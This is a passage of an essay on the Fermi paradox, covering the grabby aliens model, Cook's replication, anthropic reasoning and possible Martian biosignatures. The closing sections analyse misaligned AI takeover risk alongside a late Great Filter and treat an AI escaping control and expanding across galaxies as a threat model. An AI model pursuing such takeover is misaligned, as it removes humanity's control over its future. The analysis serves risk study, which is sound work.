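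| Speed | Chance of an empty sky if 1% of galaxies are full | If 10% are full | If 50% are full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 0.004% | practically zero | practically zero |
| 50% of light speed | 93% | 48% | 0.8% |
| 80% of light speed | 99% | 90% | 52% |
| 99% of light speed | 99.97% | 99.7% | 98% |

If 40 percent of galaxies are full and civilizations expand at three quarters of light speed, the chance of seeing one is about even. This agrees with Hanson and colleagues, who say that grabby civilizations expanding faster than about three quarters of light speed are more likely to be unseen than seen. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Once we can see them, it's too late*, is therefore not surprised that we don't live in the brief period of warning before a front arrives.

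The table also weakens the argument for high speed. An empty sky is strong evidence that expanders move fast only if they already hold a large part of the universe. If they hold 1 percent or less, an empty sky is almost as likely at half of light speed as at 99 percent of it. Hanson and colleagues' case for high speed therefore depends on a large share, which they get by assuming that our date is typical. An empty sky also means that we can't live in the universe Kipping describes, half filled by expanders moving at a tenth of light speed, unless those expanders are nearly invisible.

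Invisible expansion, as in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, is a plausible alternative. Hanson and colleagues allow for a milder version, in which alien territory looks only slightly different and nobody has noticed yet. The rest of their model would still apply, but we could no longer infer how fast civilizations expand from the absence of visible aliens. Astronomers might also find faint circular borders stretching across the sky.

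### What the model predicts

Hanson and colleagues estimate in their summary that grabby civilizations now control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, though the range in the body of the paper is a third to a half. Each civilization would hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies by the time its neighbors stopped it. Hanson and colleagues expect our descendants, if they expand too, to meet a grabby civilization in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. If humanity stayed at home, another civilization would take about twice as long to reach us, because only one side would be moving.

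The time civilizations wait to meet a neighbor depends on the assumptions. In a simulation with a power of 6 and expansion at half of light speed, the middle half of civilizations would wait between 490 million and 2.2 billion years. With a power of 12 and expansion at three quarters of light speed, they would wait between 190 and 880 million years. At higher powers, more civilizations begin at nearly the same time, so they start closer together.

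Expanding civilizations are far more common in the grabby aliens model than in Kipping's fastest case, which has one per billion galaxies. Kipping lets them arise at a steady rate from early on, so a few old ones have had time to fill an enormous volume. In the grabby aliens model, most are fairly recent and have each filled less space, so it takes more of them to fill the same volume. Two models in which about half the universe is full can therefore differ greatly in how many civilizations filled it.

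The power law is an approximation, and it fits worst if humanity is among the earliest grabby civilizations. Those cases also give the longest waits and the largest territories, so the upper ends of these ranges are less reliable than the rest.

### How many quiet civilizations there could be

The model gives an estimate of how often grabby civilizations arise, but it doesn't directly estimate how often quiet ones do. Hanson and colleagues connect the two through p, the chance that a quiet civilization gives rise to a grabby one. If p is one in 100, there are 100 quiet civilizations for every grabby one. Since the number of grabby civilizations is already fixed, there can be many more quiet ones only if p is very small.

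The table gives their limits for a power of 6 and quiet civilizations that last a million years. The last column shows what a less extreme value of p would imply.

| Where another quiet civilization might be | Largest p at which to expect one | Expected number if p is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Active anywhere in the universe at a time we could now see | about 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| In our galaxy, at any time in the past | about 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
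| Active in our galaxy now | about 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 |

The last limit on p falls in proportion as civilizations' lifetimes get shorter. In Garrett's scenario, where one or two civilizations exist in the Galaxy at a time and each lasts at most 200 years, p would have to be no more than about one in 50 billion.

Under the model, anyone who expects our galaxy to have held another civilization must accept a p of at most one in 10,000, but someone who thinks our galaxy never held one can believe that p is high. In *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, Hanson corrects two astronomers, Kipping and Avi Loeb, who misread this limit as a prediction that humanity has at most a one in 10,000 chance of becoming grabby.

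A low p would suggest that humanity is unlikely ever to spread, but like any late filter, it would not necessarily mean extinction. An AI that displaced its makers and then expanded would raise p.

### Hard steps, red dwarfs and untestable speeds

In a video that Hanson quotes, Kipping made three objections to the grabby model: nobody knows whether the hard-steps model is true, small red stars may not be habitable, and expansion near light speed makes the theory impossible to refute.

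The grabby aliens model depends on the assumption that some hard steps occurred. In 2021 Hanson and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published criticism of this basic idea, but Mills and colleagues have since published one. They claim only to have a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have falsified it, but that is enough to leave open the possibility that the power n is as low as zero. With no hard steps, civilizations would appear a fairly regular time after suitable planets form, and because star formation peaked long ago, we might not be early at all. But even one hard step would make our earliness puzzling again if red dwarf planets can stay habitable for trillions of years.

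Kipping prefers to assume that planets around small stars can't produce civilizations, at least of creatures like us. This would explain why we live near a fairly large star and remove most of our earliness. Hanson admits that it is modestly surprising that we orbit a star as big as the Sun. He replies that planets around small stars face more obstacles, but that ocean worlds, which are common, avoid many of them. The question is still open. Showing that planets around small stars are worse places for life wouldn't be enough to support Kipping's assumption, which requires that almost none of them produce civilizations.

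The other half of Kipping's alternative, that intelligence may be close to inevitable on planets like ours, is harder to accept. If it is true, nearly all of the filter lies between our present stage and visible expansion, unless such planets are extraordinarily rare. Kipping suggests that for some reason this transition doesn't happen. Hanson answers that engineers' calculations suggest colonization is feasible and that competition would favor it. He finds it easier to believe that the right kind of planet is extremely rare, or that life usually gets stuck early in some bad form.

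Both sides are partly right about whether the theory can be tested. Kipping and Lewis acknowledge that searches of other galaxies could in principle verify it. Hanson adds that humanity will learn from its own engineering how fast expanders can travel. But if they travel at 99 percent of light speed, we would almost certainly see an empty sky whether they had filled half of the universe or none of it, so more surveys that find nothing could not refute that version of the theory.

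Loeb also objected that travel near light speed would take unrealistic amounts of energy and shielding. Hanson replies that these aliens are millions or billions of years ahead of us and that he inferred their high speed from data rather than assuming it. That inference depends on expanders being common, though, so Loeb's objection still has force. If engineering limits ruled out speeds much above half of light speed, the best conclusion would be that expanders hold much less of the universe than Hanson thinks.

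### Cook's replication

In 2022, Tristan Cook rebuilt the model using probability distributions for eight unknowns, where Hanson and colleagues had used single estimates and ranges. The unknowns include the number and difficulty of hard steps, how long planets stay habitable, how fast grabby civilizations expand and what fraction of civilizations become grabby. He then updated these distributions on the evidence that we arrived about 4.5 billion years into our planet's habitable life and see no grabby civilizations.

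The probability that we are alone in the observable universe depends almost entirely on how one counts observers. The table shows this probability for three starting views about how easily civilizations arise.

| Starting view | Under SIA | Under SSA, counting only civilizations that haven't expanded | Under SSA, counting everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | under 0.1% | 64% | 68% |
| Middle | under 0.1% | 85% | 89% |
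| Pessimistic | under 0.1% | 92% | 95% |

The self-indication assumption (SIA) favors worlds with many civilizations like ours. Where such civilizations are common, some usually become grabby, so SIA makes other grabby civilizations nearly certain. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) favors worlds where we are typical, and we would be typical in a universe with few hard steps and short-lived planets even if there were no aliens. If SSA is applied to all observers, including those inside grabby civilizations, it gives a further reason to doubt that such civilizations exist, because if they did, most observers would live inside them, and we don't.

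Contact is unlikely soon even in the worlds that SIA favors. In the simulated world that fitted best, about 7,000 grabby civilizations arise in a region the size of the observable universe, and they already hold about 22 percent of it. Assuming none is visible yet, the chance that light from one reaches us in the next century is about one in 20 million. Cook thinks such results matter mainly for the design of advanced AI.

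The SSA column conflicts with the grabby aliens paper, which implicitly used SSA and concluded that expanders are on their way. Cook traced the conflict to the paper's use of two different comparison groups, which may be a mistake. Hanson and colleagues estimated the number of hard steps from the time Earth has left, which amounts to comparing us with observers on planets that last about as long as Earth. But they argued that we are early by comparing us with all civilizations. If we are compared only with observers on planets like ours, several hard steps are plausible but we are not especially early. Among all civilizations, we would be early if there were many hard steps and many long-lived planets, but our position on a short-lived planet is evidence against that combination.

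Hanson (2022), in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, replied that this mostly restates his own point. Without a deadline, one has to assume either few hard steps or short-lived planets, which is what Cook's calculation finds. Hanson also objected to Cook's priors. The three priors had medians of zero, one and three hard steps, and the median for the longest time a planet stays habitable was about 10 billion years. Hanson puts the actual median lifetime of planets at 5,000 billion years.

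He then separated two reasons why our being on a short-lived planet is evidence against the hypothesis that long-lived planets are habitable. One is that there are many long-lived planets we might have been on, which weakens the hypothesis by a factor of ten for every hundredfold increase in the maximum lifetime. The other is the Tⁿ law, under which a planet that lasts 4,000 times as long as ours is 4,000 times as likely to produce a civilization if that takes one hard step, and 16 million times as likely if it takes two. Hanson says a deadline cancels this second, much larger effect, because no new civilizations can arise during the long-lived planets' extra time.

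Cook answered that the deadline cancels only part of long-lived planets' advantage. Suppose the deadline falls 20 billion years after the Big Bang and a planet became habitable at 5 billion. It has 15 billion years to produce a civilization, about three times as long as Earth. With six hard steps, it is still 3⁶, or 729, times as likely to produce one as an Earth-like planet. In his simplified test, the deadline helped, but not enough to outweigh the advantage of assuming that long-lived planets rarely produce civilizations. Cook conceded that evidence other than Earth's remaining time might justify more hard steps than he had assumed.

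Cook has the stronger argument in this exchange on whether a deadline makes us typical. With a deadline, our date is ordinary, but our star is still somewhat unusual. Hanson is right that the answer depends heavily on the priors. When Cook raised the median for planets' maximum habitable lifetime to 500 billion years, the probability under SSA that we are alone fell from 85 to about 58 percent.

### Which conclusions survive a change of model

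The models agree that even a very low rate of expansion is enough to fill much of the universe. This result requires that travel between galaxies is possible and that expanders last, but it doesn't depend on hard steps, a typical date or any rule for counting observers. The visibility effect doesn't need these last three assumptions either, because it depends only on geometry. An empty sky is strong evidence against conspicuous expanders moving at a tenth of light speed, but hardly any evidence against expanders moving at close to light speed.

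Many quiet civilizations are also still hard to reconcile with a good chance of expanding, though the numbers change a great deal. In Kipping's half-filled universe with slow expanders and an early start, there is one expander per million galaxies. For a typical galaxy to have produced one civilization of any kind, p, the chance that a civilization expands, would have to be about one in a million. If expanders travel near light speed, p would have to be about one in a billion, compared with one in 10,000 in the grabby model. If expanders are rarer than these models suppose, p would have to be even smaller.

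The existence of grabby civilizations, their share of the universe and the date of contact are much less certain. Neither Hanson's 40 to 50 percent nor Kipping's 63 percent comes from observing an expander. The two figures also do little to confirm each other, because both calculations assume that civilizations like ours mark the times and places where expanders begin, which pushes the answer toward a partly filled universe.

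Better knowledge of red dwarf planets would help settle the matter. If those planets turn out to be uninhabitable, most of our apparent earliness disappears, and so does Hanson's main reason for believing in a deadline. If they can support advanced life for trillions of years, Cook finds that grabby civilizations are likely to lie in our future even under SSA.

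## Observer-counting arguments and what finding alien life would mean

In Cook's and Kipping's models, the self-indication assumption (SIA) makes it likely that expanding civilizations exist somewhere. Katja Grace argued in 2010 that the same assumption makes it unlikely that humanity will become one. SIA favors the possibility that many civilizations reach our stage, because more observers would then be in our situation. But we see no expanding civilizations, so hardly any of those that reached our stage can have gone on to expand visibly.

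### Three worlds with three planets

Grace illustrated the argument with a diagram of three possible worlds, which Hanson explained in *Very Bad News*. Each world has three planets, exactly one of which colonizes space. The worlds differ in the stage at which the other two stop.

| Where the filter is | Planets with simple life | Planets that reach our stage | Planets that colonize space |
|---|---|---|---|
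| Before life | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Before intelligence | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Before colonization | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Suppose the three worlds start out equally likely and every planet has the same number of inhabitants at every stage. Weighting each world by its total number of inhabitants changes the odds to 3:5:7. We know we are at the middle stage, and counting only the inhabitants there changes the odds to 1:1:3. The probability that the filter is still ahead has risen from one third to three fifths. With a million planets in each world instead of three, it would be nearly 100 percent.

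The filter could also be partly behind us and partly ahead. Xu's *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* considers a case where the chance that a star produces a civilization at our stage, multiplied by the chance that such a civilization expands, is about 10⁻¹⁰. Suppose the chance of reaching our stage is between 10⁻¹⁰ and 1, with each factor-of-ten range equally likely. SIA then gives a 90 percent probability that the chance of reaching our stage is above one in ten, which would put the chance of expanding below one in a billion.

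Hanson already accepted SIA, partly because it blocks an older doomsday argument, according to which most members of a growing population live shortly before its end, so we probably do too. He therefore found Grace's argument hard to reject. He wrote that he had drastically raised his estimate of existential risk and was far more eager to improve refuges.

### Other ways of counting observers

In her thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, Grace (2010) compared SIA with the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and with full non-indexical conditioning, a rule developed by the statistician Radford Neal. Neal's rule favors worlds where it is more likely that someone has exactly your experiences. That chance grows with the number of people like you, so the rule usually gives results close to SIA's.

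SSA's results depend on the reference class, the group you treat yourself as randomly drawn from. The table shows how each rule applies to Grace's three worlds.

| Rule | Filter before life | Filter before intelligence | Filter before colonization |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| SSA, counting only our stage | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| SSA, counting our stage and the next | 29% | 29% | 43% |
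| SSA, counting all three stages | 35% | 21% | 45% |

SSA shifts probability between worlds only when they differ in how many members of the reference class the filter removes. If the class includes people in the far future, a late filter makes us more typical by preventing most of them from existing.

SIA usually cancels this effect. If n people are at our stage and t people are in the whole class, SSA weights a world by n/t. SIA multiplies this by t, which leaves n, so the probabilities don't change if n is the same in every world. But in the filter case we don't know how many other planets have people at our stage, so worlds with more of these people become more likely. This is why Grace argues in *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument* that SIA strengthens the SSA argument here.

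In *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, Grace concludes that we can expect larger filters ahead without settling which rule is right. This conclusion is too strong, because SSA with a narrow reference class gives no shift. Neal's rule also gives no shift if the universe is so large that, in each of the three worlds, someone is sure to have your exact experiences. The large shift comes from SIA, so anyone who doubts SIA should also doubt most of the shift toward larger future filters.

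### What an empty sky adds

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, applied SIA to Olson's model of expanding bubbles. They asked how it should change our estimates of two quantities: q, the chance that a civilization at our stage goes on to expand between galaxies, and v, the highest practical speed of expansion as a fraction of light speed. If such civilizations arise at rate γ, the number who find themselves in unoccupied space today is proportional to

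γ × e^(−γqv³s)

where s is a constant that depends on the history of planet formation and cosmic expansion. Nobody knows γ, so Olson and Ord gave each power of ten the same probability over a very wide range. Averaging over that range leaves a weight of 1/(qv³). SIA therefore divides the earlier probability of each value of q by q, and that of each value of v by v³, before rescaling them to add up to one.

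Suppose the highest practical speed is initially equally likely to be 10 percent or 90 percent of light speed. Slow expansion leaves 729 times as much room for civilizations like ours, so the probability of the lower speed rises from 50 to 99.9 percent. Similarly, if q is initially equally likely to be one in 10 or one in 1,000, the probability of the lower value rises to 99 percent.

A failure to find expanders in the sky can undo the change in v. Slow expanders are visible for a long time before they arrive, so astronomers should see some if they are as common as SIA implies. If a survey finds none but would have detected a share F of the expanders whose light has reached us, the weight on each speed v becomes 1/(v³ + F(1 − v³)).

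| Share of expanders the survey would detect | Probability of the slow case after finding none |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 98.5% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 100% | 50% |

An empty sky does not bring the estimate of q, the chance that a civilization expands, back up. The number of expanders depends on q multiplied by γ, the frequency of civilizations, so we would see the same sky whether many civilizations rarely expand or a few often do. Only humanity's own successful expansion would raise the estimate again, and by then it would be too late for the estimate to serve as a warning.

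The low q could have a harmless cause, such as a preference for staying home. Olson and Ord split q into the chance of surviving and the chance of expanding after surviving, and found that SIA lowers both estimates. How far the survival estimate falls depends on how low you thought the chance could be. If you thought 50 and 100 percent were equally likely, your average estimate drops only from 75 to 67 percent. Most of the reduction in q comes from whichever step you were less sure about.

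Olson and Ord also propose a test. If SIA is right, they expect fast spacecraft to prove surprisingly difficult, including those of Breakthrough Starshot, a project that aimed for a fifth of light speed. Evidence that high speeds are practical would count against SIA and so against the pessimism about survival. But the test depends on what share of expanders existing observations would have revealed, which they leave open. If the share is close to 100 percent, SIA makes no special prediction about speed, and fast spacecraft would not change the pessimistic estimate of q.

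### Decision weights instead of probabilities

Stuart Armstrong's *anthropic decision theory* guides choices without estimating how probable it is that we live in a crowded universe. People in identical situations who reason identically will make the same choice, so a choice matters more if more copies of the chooser exist. Each world is therefore weighted by its ordinary probability multiplied by the number of copies. For someone who wants to maximize total value across all copies, this leads to the same actions as SIA. *Anthropics and Fermi* similarly argues that the best forecast matches SIA if you add up its accuracy across all observers, and SSA if you average it.

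In 2019, Finnveden applied decision weights to the Fermi paradox, and *Decision relevance of worlds and ADT implementations* later built on his work. He concluded that we should act as if other civilizations will be the first to claim about 95 percent of the space that Earth's descendants could reach.

His treatment of late filters is more reassuring than Grace's. In one possible world, a million civilizations reach our stage and each can affect only its own planet. In another, one civilization reaches our stage and can settle a million planets. The first world has a million times as many copies of our choice, but each copy affects a millionth as much, so the two worlds deserve attention roughly in proportion to their ordinary probabilities. This cancellation works only for people who care about total value everywhere, and it doesn't reassure someone who mainly wants to know whether humanity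 will survive.

### Simulated observers

SIA may favor the hypothesis that civilizations expand and run simulations even more strongly than it favors a late filter. Xu, whose post draws on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, points out that an intergalactic civilization could run computer simulations of people at our stage. Even if it used only a small share of its resources for this, the simulated people could vastly outnumber the natural ones. In Xu's example, each galaxy has a trillion times as many people in our apparent situation if civilizations expand and run simulations as it would if civilizations were common but never expanded, so SIA favors expansion by a trillion to one.

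The number of simulations is greatest when civilizations have taken over nearly all the available matter. One expanding civilization per region is enough for that, so having more civilizations would add few simulations. Xu concludes that SIA gives us overwhelming reason to think we are simulated, but no strong reason to think that civilizations outside the simulation face a late filter.

Readers of Xu's post replied that we might be doomed anyway. If we are not simulated, the simulated people are irrelevant and Grace's argument applies in full. If we are simulated, our simulation will probably end before we spread far, since simulating a galaxy of settlers takes much more computing power than simulating one planet. Both points are fair, but having our simulation switched off is a very different danger from nuclear war or an engineered disease, and we could do little to prepare for it. The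 case where we are not simulated matters more for decisions, because our actions could then affect far more.

The exchange makes SIA harder to accept. In a well-known thought experiment, physicists are about to test two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A "presumptuous philosopher" who accepts SIA tells them the test is unnecessary, because the theory with more observers is a trillion times as likely. Anyone who finds that absurd has the same reason to reject near-certainty about a late filter. Xu and Shulman do not endorse SIA and prefer something closer to Armstrong's approach.

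### What life on Mars would change

Bostrom hopes that Mars is sterile because life that arose independently there would rule out some early filters. This reasoning does not depend on SIA. For a rough calculation, suppose that the whole filter is in one of four places, with the probabilities in the second column below, and that each discovery is practically impossible if the filter comes before the stage discovered and equally likely wherever else the filter is.

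| Where the filter is | Before any discovery | After independent microbes | After independent complex life | After a dead civilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Between microbes and complex life | 30% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Between complex life and civilization | 20% | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| Ahead of us | 10% | 17% | 33% | 100% |

Microbes are only moderately bad news here, because two early steps could still contain the filter. To update the probability of a late filter, divide it by one minus the probability previously given to the steps now ruled out. Someone who had put 90 percent on the origin of life and 1 percent on a late filter would now put 10 percent on a late filter. The discovery would therefore be a greater shock to someone who, like Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, explains the silence mainly by the rarity of life. Verendel and Häggström, in *Fermi's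 paradox, Extraterrestrial Life and the Future of Humanity*, similarly found that whether a discovery of life is bad news depends critically on the prior.

Martian microbes might also be related to us, because meteorites can carry life between planets. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of finding transplanted microbes wherever the filter is, and a separate 20 percent chance of finding independent ones if life starts easily. Finding microbes of unknown ancestry would then raise the probability of a late filter from 10 percent to only about 13 percent. That probability would return to 10 percent if biologists showed that the microbes shared our ancestry, or rise to 17 percent if they showed a separate origin.

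Martian life that shared an origin with ours could still be bad news if life can also travel between stars. *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* argues that SIA favors universes where life spreads this way, since one origin could then seed billions of planets. In such a universe, the Galaxy would be full of life even if life originated extremely rarely, so some later step would have to explain why we see no alien civilizations. But getting from Mars to Earth is much easier than crossing between stars, so finding related life on Mars would be only weak evidence that life can travel between stars.

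### Civilizations that are not vast

In *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news*, Hanson (2021) argues that it would be a bad sign to find a civilization that is ahead of us but has not visibly changed the stars. He was answering a suggestion that alien probes in our skies would be a hopeful sign. Such a civilization would show that the steps up to its level are passable, but the total filter would be just as large. More of it would therefore have to lie above that level, and we would still have to face it. He also thought that any visitors from such a civilization would probably be here to stop us from expanding.

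Wilman and colleagues are more hopeful. If signs of technology turn out to be about as common as signs of life, they would place the filter in the past and take confidence from the example of other civilizations. The disagreement is partly about whether we hope to survive or to spread. Finding a thousand ancient civilizations that never left home would be good evidence that ours can survive, but a bad sign for its chances of spreading. Hanson is right about expansion, which is what the Great Filter concerns.

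Wilman and colleagues also say that finding signs of life without signs of technology would be evidence of a late filter. That claim is too strong, because a galaxy full of microbes would fit a filter at the emergence of complex cells or intelligence just as well.

The two possible outcomes of a search cannot both be bad news. If finding microbes on Mars would raise the probability of a late filter, failing to find them must lower it, at least slightly. Hanson argues that finding only dead space, however far we look, is also bad news because it makes the total filter larger. This holds for searches for vast civilizations, where detecting one would be good news and finding another hundred thousand galaxies empty would be slightly bad news.

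People who accept SIA should be less moved by most of these discoveries. SIA already implies that the early steps are about as easy as the evidence allows, so finding Martian microbes would change their views little. This applies to Hanson, who endorses SIA in the same post. In Olson and Ord's calculation, even detecting a vast civilization leaves the estimate of q unchanged, because it could mean either that civilizations often expand or that there are very many of them.

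### Cheyava Falls and K2-18 b

The strongest candidate so far is Cheyava Falls, a mudstone that NASA's Perseverance rover drilled in an ancient Martian river channel. It contains tiny "leopard spot" minerals alongside organic carbon. On Earth, microbes can leave such patterns when they consume organic matter, but scientists have not ruled out a non-biological cause, according to Space Daily's *In an ancient Martian river channel, Perseverance drilled into a mudstone* (2026). NASA announced the find in September 2025 as a potential biosignature, not a detection of life.

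In June 2026, researchers reported that Perseverance had confirmed large, complex carbon molecules in the surrounding Bright Angel formation (Thompson, 2026, *NASA Mars rover finds record-breaking trove of organic molecules*). Ordinary chemistry could also have produced these molecules. Inyama (2026) reports in *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock* that only samples brought back to Earth can settle the question.

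Evidence this ambiguous should barely change anyone's view of the filter. Suppose Perseverance's findings are three times as likely if Mars once had microbes as if it never did. Under the earlier assumptions about meteorites, the probability of a late filter rises from 10 to about 11 percent.

The evidence from K2-18 b, a planet about 124 light-years away, is weaker. In April 2025 a team led from the University of Cambridge reported signs of dimethyl sulfide or a related gas in its atmosphere. On Earth these gases come mainly from living things, but other astronomers disputed whether the data showed either gas, and dimethyl sulfide can form without life. Still, we would learn more about the filter from confirmed life there than from confirmed life on Mars, because life on K2-18 b would be much less likely to share an origin with ours.

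## What the silence implies for the probability and stakes of AI misalignment

Strong evidence for a late filter would be bad news for humanity, but it would also make an AI takeover less likely. A lethal late filter stops practically every civilization before it expands. A misaligned AI that took over would probably expand, so a civilization that produced one would have passed the filter.

### Two dangers that exclude each other

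*When two existential risks are better than one* (Miller, 2018) calls the dangers of a late filter unrelated to AI and of misaligned AI anti-correlated, and argues that humanity faces at most one of them. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that such a filter will destroy humanity and, if there is no such filter, a 20 percent chance that a misaligned AI will take over. AI then adds 16 percentage points, a fifth of the remaining 80, for a total risk of 36 percent. The table shows the results for other estimates.

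| Chance of a late filter | Chance of AI takeover if there is no late filter | Overall chance of AI takeover | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 16% | 36% |
| 60% | 20% | 8% | 68% |
| 20% | 5% | 4% | 24% |
| 20% | 60% | 48% | 68% |

Tripling the chance of a late filter only halves the chance of an AI takeover. That tripling would also require strong evidence, six times as likely with a late filter as without one. In the earlier Mars example, finding microbes of independent origin raised the chance of a late filter only from 10 to 17 percent.

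The second column matters more for AI, but astronomical observations can't provide its values. The absence of visible civilizations is little help, since aligned and misaligned AIs would both be visible. The values depend on whether developers can give AI systems the goals they intend and whether they would notice a failure in time, and researchers can study both questions directly.

The two dangers exclude each other only if the late filter is lethal. If it is a physical barrier to interstellar travel, a misaligned AI could still kill everyone on Earth, but it could not spread to other stars. If half of the 60 percent in the second row is assigned to a barrier of this sort, the probability of a lethal filter is 30 percent, the probability of AI takeover is 14 percent, and the total risk is 44 percent instead of 68.

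Evidence about AI can also change estimates of the filter. In *"Cheating Death in Damascus" Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Turchin and Yampolskiy summarize Miller's argument that the more dangerous misaligned AI is for civilizations in general, the more strongly an empty sky suggests that few have reached our stage.

Evidence that powerful AI will arrive soon has a similar effect, because a lethal late filter must act before it arrives. If humanity were ten years from an AI that could expand by itself, a filter that let through only 3 in a million civilizations would have to destroy about 72 percent of the remaining civilizations every year. That is hard to believe unless the arrival of such an AI destroys them, in which case the AI must be destroyed too.

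Miller also concludes that humanity might have reason to be more optimistic if it had convincing evidence of both dangers than if it had convincing evidence of only one. If the dangers exclude each other, strong evidence for both casts doubt on the evidence itself. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that neither danger is real, a 20 percent chance that only the filter is, and a 20 percent chance that only AI is. Researchers have methods that are 80 percent likely to be reliable, in which case they produce a warning about a danger if and only if it is real. Otherwise the methods are worthless, and a separate coin toss determines whether they produce each warning. After a warning about the filter alone, the chance that neither danger is real falls to about 14 percent. After warnings about both, the methods must be worthless, so the chance is 60 percent again.

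### Precautions that have already failed

Even if most of the filter is early, the late part could leave humanity with poor odds. Hanson calculates in *Beware future filters* (2010) that if a tenth of the filter still lies ahead, humanity has less than a 1 percent chance of starting a visible expansion. (He measures the filter in powers of ten, so a tenth of twenty powers is two.)

Carl Shulman argues in *Future Filter Fatalism* (2012) that precautions against a future filter would probably fail. He compares the situation to a story philosophers call "Death in Damascus". A man meets Death in Damascus, learns that Death will come for him the next day, and flees to Aleppo, where Death is waiting because he foresaw the escape. Similarly, if almost every civilization at our stage fails, then almost none adopts a precaution that works. The fact that humanity has adopted a precaution is therefore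 strong evidence that it doesn't work.

This argument is stronger the more common the precaution is. If a million civilizations reached our stage and one in ten tried it, then 100,000 tried it and none went on to expand visibly, so its success rate is probably no higher than about 3 in 100,000. If only one in 100,000 tried it, there were about ten attempts, and a success rate as high as 26 percent would still be consistent with an empty sky. Shulman accepts that a precaution might work if a bizarre fluke made it possible. Knowing about the Great Filter is not unusual enough, because other civilizations would have worked it out too.

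Hanson's interest in refuges faces the same problem. A commenter on the forum post *Late great filter is not bad news* pointed out that if shelters worked, some civilizations would have survived in them and colonized the universe. The post defends spending on late filters because more copies of us exist in universes where the filter is late. The same commenter objected that copies in universes with an early filter can each affect a larger share of their universe. This is the cancellation Finnveden found.

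One better reply to fatalism is that an empty sky is evidence only against precautions that lead to visible expansion. A precaution that saved every civilization but kept it at home would leave the sky just as empty. Shulman adds that a precaution can be worth taking even if failure remains almost certain. More importantly, his argument applies only if there is a late filter. If there is a 20 percent chance of a late filter, a precaution that would otherwise reduce extinction risk by ten percentage points still reduces it by eight on average, even if it never works against such a filter.

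We can also reason from AI risk to the number of civilizations. If careful study showed that an ordinary precaution would protect nearly any civilization that took it, we should start to doubt that many civilizations had reached our stage.

### Trying what others have not

James Miller and D. Felton accept part of the fatalist argument and look for strategies that other civilizations are unlikely to have tried. In a 2017 paper that Turchin and Yampolskiy quote, they argue that promising strategies that need few resources are the most likely to have failed already. They therefore suggest that humanity look for knowledge that was unavailable to earlier civilizations. Their example is dark energy, which might have been impossible to detect a billion years ago because the universe had not yet expanded enough. They also propose that astronomers search for planets destroyed by physics experiments.

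*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Miller and Felton, who apply this reasoning to AI. They argue that a friendly AI that got out of control might have left a trace. We see no such traces, so civilizations have probably not tried and failed many times to build a friendly AI. Miller and Felton conclude that the paradox should make humanity slightly more willing to build a self-improving AI, because a failed attempt could be so visible.

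The silence is a poor reason to hurry to build a friendly AI. A friendly AI should leave a trace, as a misaligned one should, so if many civilizations reached our stage, something kept nearly all of them from building either. It would probably stop us too. Miller and Felton suggest that earlier civilizations may have found evidence that building a friendly AI was too difficult or too dangerous.

Rushing to build AI looks like a bad gamble even if AI offers a real chance of escaping a late filter. If there is a 20 percent chance of a late filter, and a 10 percent chance that rushing would get humanity past it, rushing raises the chance of survival by two percentage points. If rushing also raises the risk of AI takeover from 20 to 30 percent when there is no late filter, it lowers the chance of survival by eight points.

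Turchin and Yampolskiy instead propose that humanity use a random generator to decide which technologies to develop and which to abandon. This might avoid the mistake that every other civilization made. They admit that the odds would be poor, because if the strategy saved one civilization in ten and 100 had tried it, we should see about ten, and we see none. They therefore suggest about seven random yes-or-no choices, which have 128 possible outcomes, for a survival chance of at best about 1 percent.

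Random choices could also destroy everyone, since a civilization might abandon a technology it needs. Turchin and Yampolskiy therefore suggest first tossing a coin to decide whether to use the random strategy.

Readers of the forum version of their proposal tested the idea on a one-question exam in which students guess the fruit the examiner has in mind. A student who knows that an equally clever student has already failed should avoid the obvious answer. If the students don't know who goes first, choosing at random can help. Suppose the answer is apple with probability 60 percent and pear with probability 40 percent, and the second student takes the exam only if the first fails. Someone passes 60 percent of the time if both would say apple, but 76 percent of the time if each says apple with probability 60 percent and pear otherwise.

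But the first student's own chance falls from 60 to 52 percent. Random choice therefore appeals more to someone who wants at least one civilization to survive than to someone who mainly wants humanity to survive. Turchin and Yampolskiy also say that it makes sense only if we are sure that other explanations of the Fermi paradox are false, and nobody is close to being sure of that.

Another suggestion, from Paul Almond, is that humanity adopt a policy of staying invisible. If other civilizations reason the same way, they will have adopted it too, which would explain the silence without implying that civilizations die out. Humanity's choice might be evidence about what other civilizations did, but it could not cause them to have survived. The policy would also require a large sacrifice even if there were no late filter to escape.

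### If nobody else is coming

If the filter is early, misaligned AI is still a danger, and the stakes are higher because there may be no other civilization to use the space that humanity could have reached. If we are alone, a misaligned AI that took over could decide what happens in all 762 million galaxies that Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion probes could reach. Rutt writes in *The Silent Sky and the Test Ahead* that humanity may be the universe's only chance to come to life.

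Bostrom estimated that each second of delay in colonizing space loses the potential for at least 10¹⁴ human lives, because stars burn their fuel while nobody uses the energy. That estimate covers only a delay, but if humanity permanently lost control to AI, everything it might have done with those stars would be lost, unless the AI did something valuable with them.

A misaligned AI could fill distant galaxies with something worthless, or die on Earth and leave them empty. The difference matters a lot if other civilizations would eventually reach those galaxies, but little if none would.

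### If others would take the space

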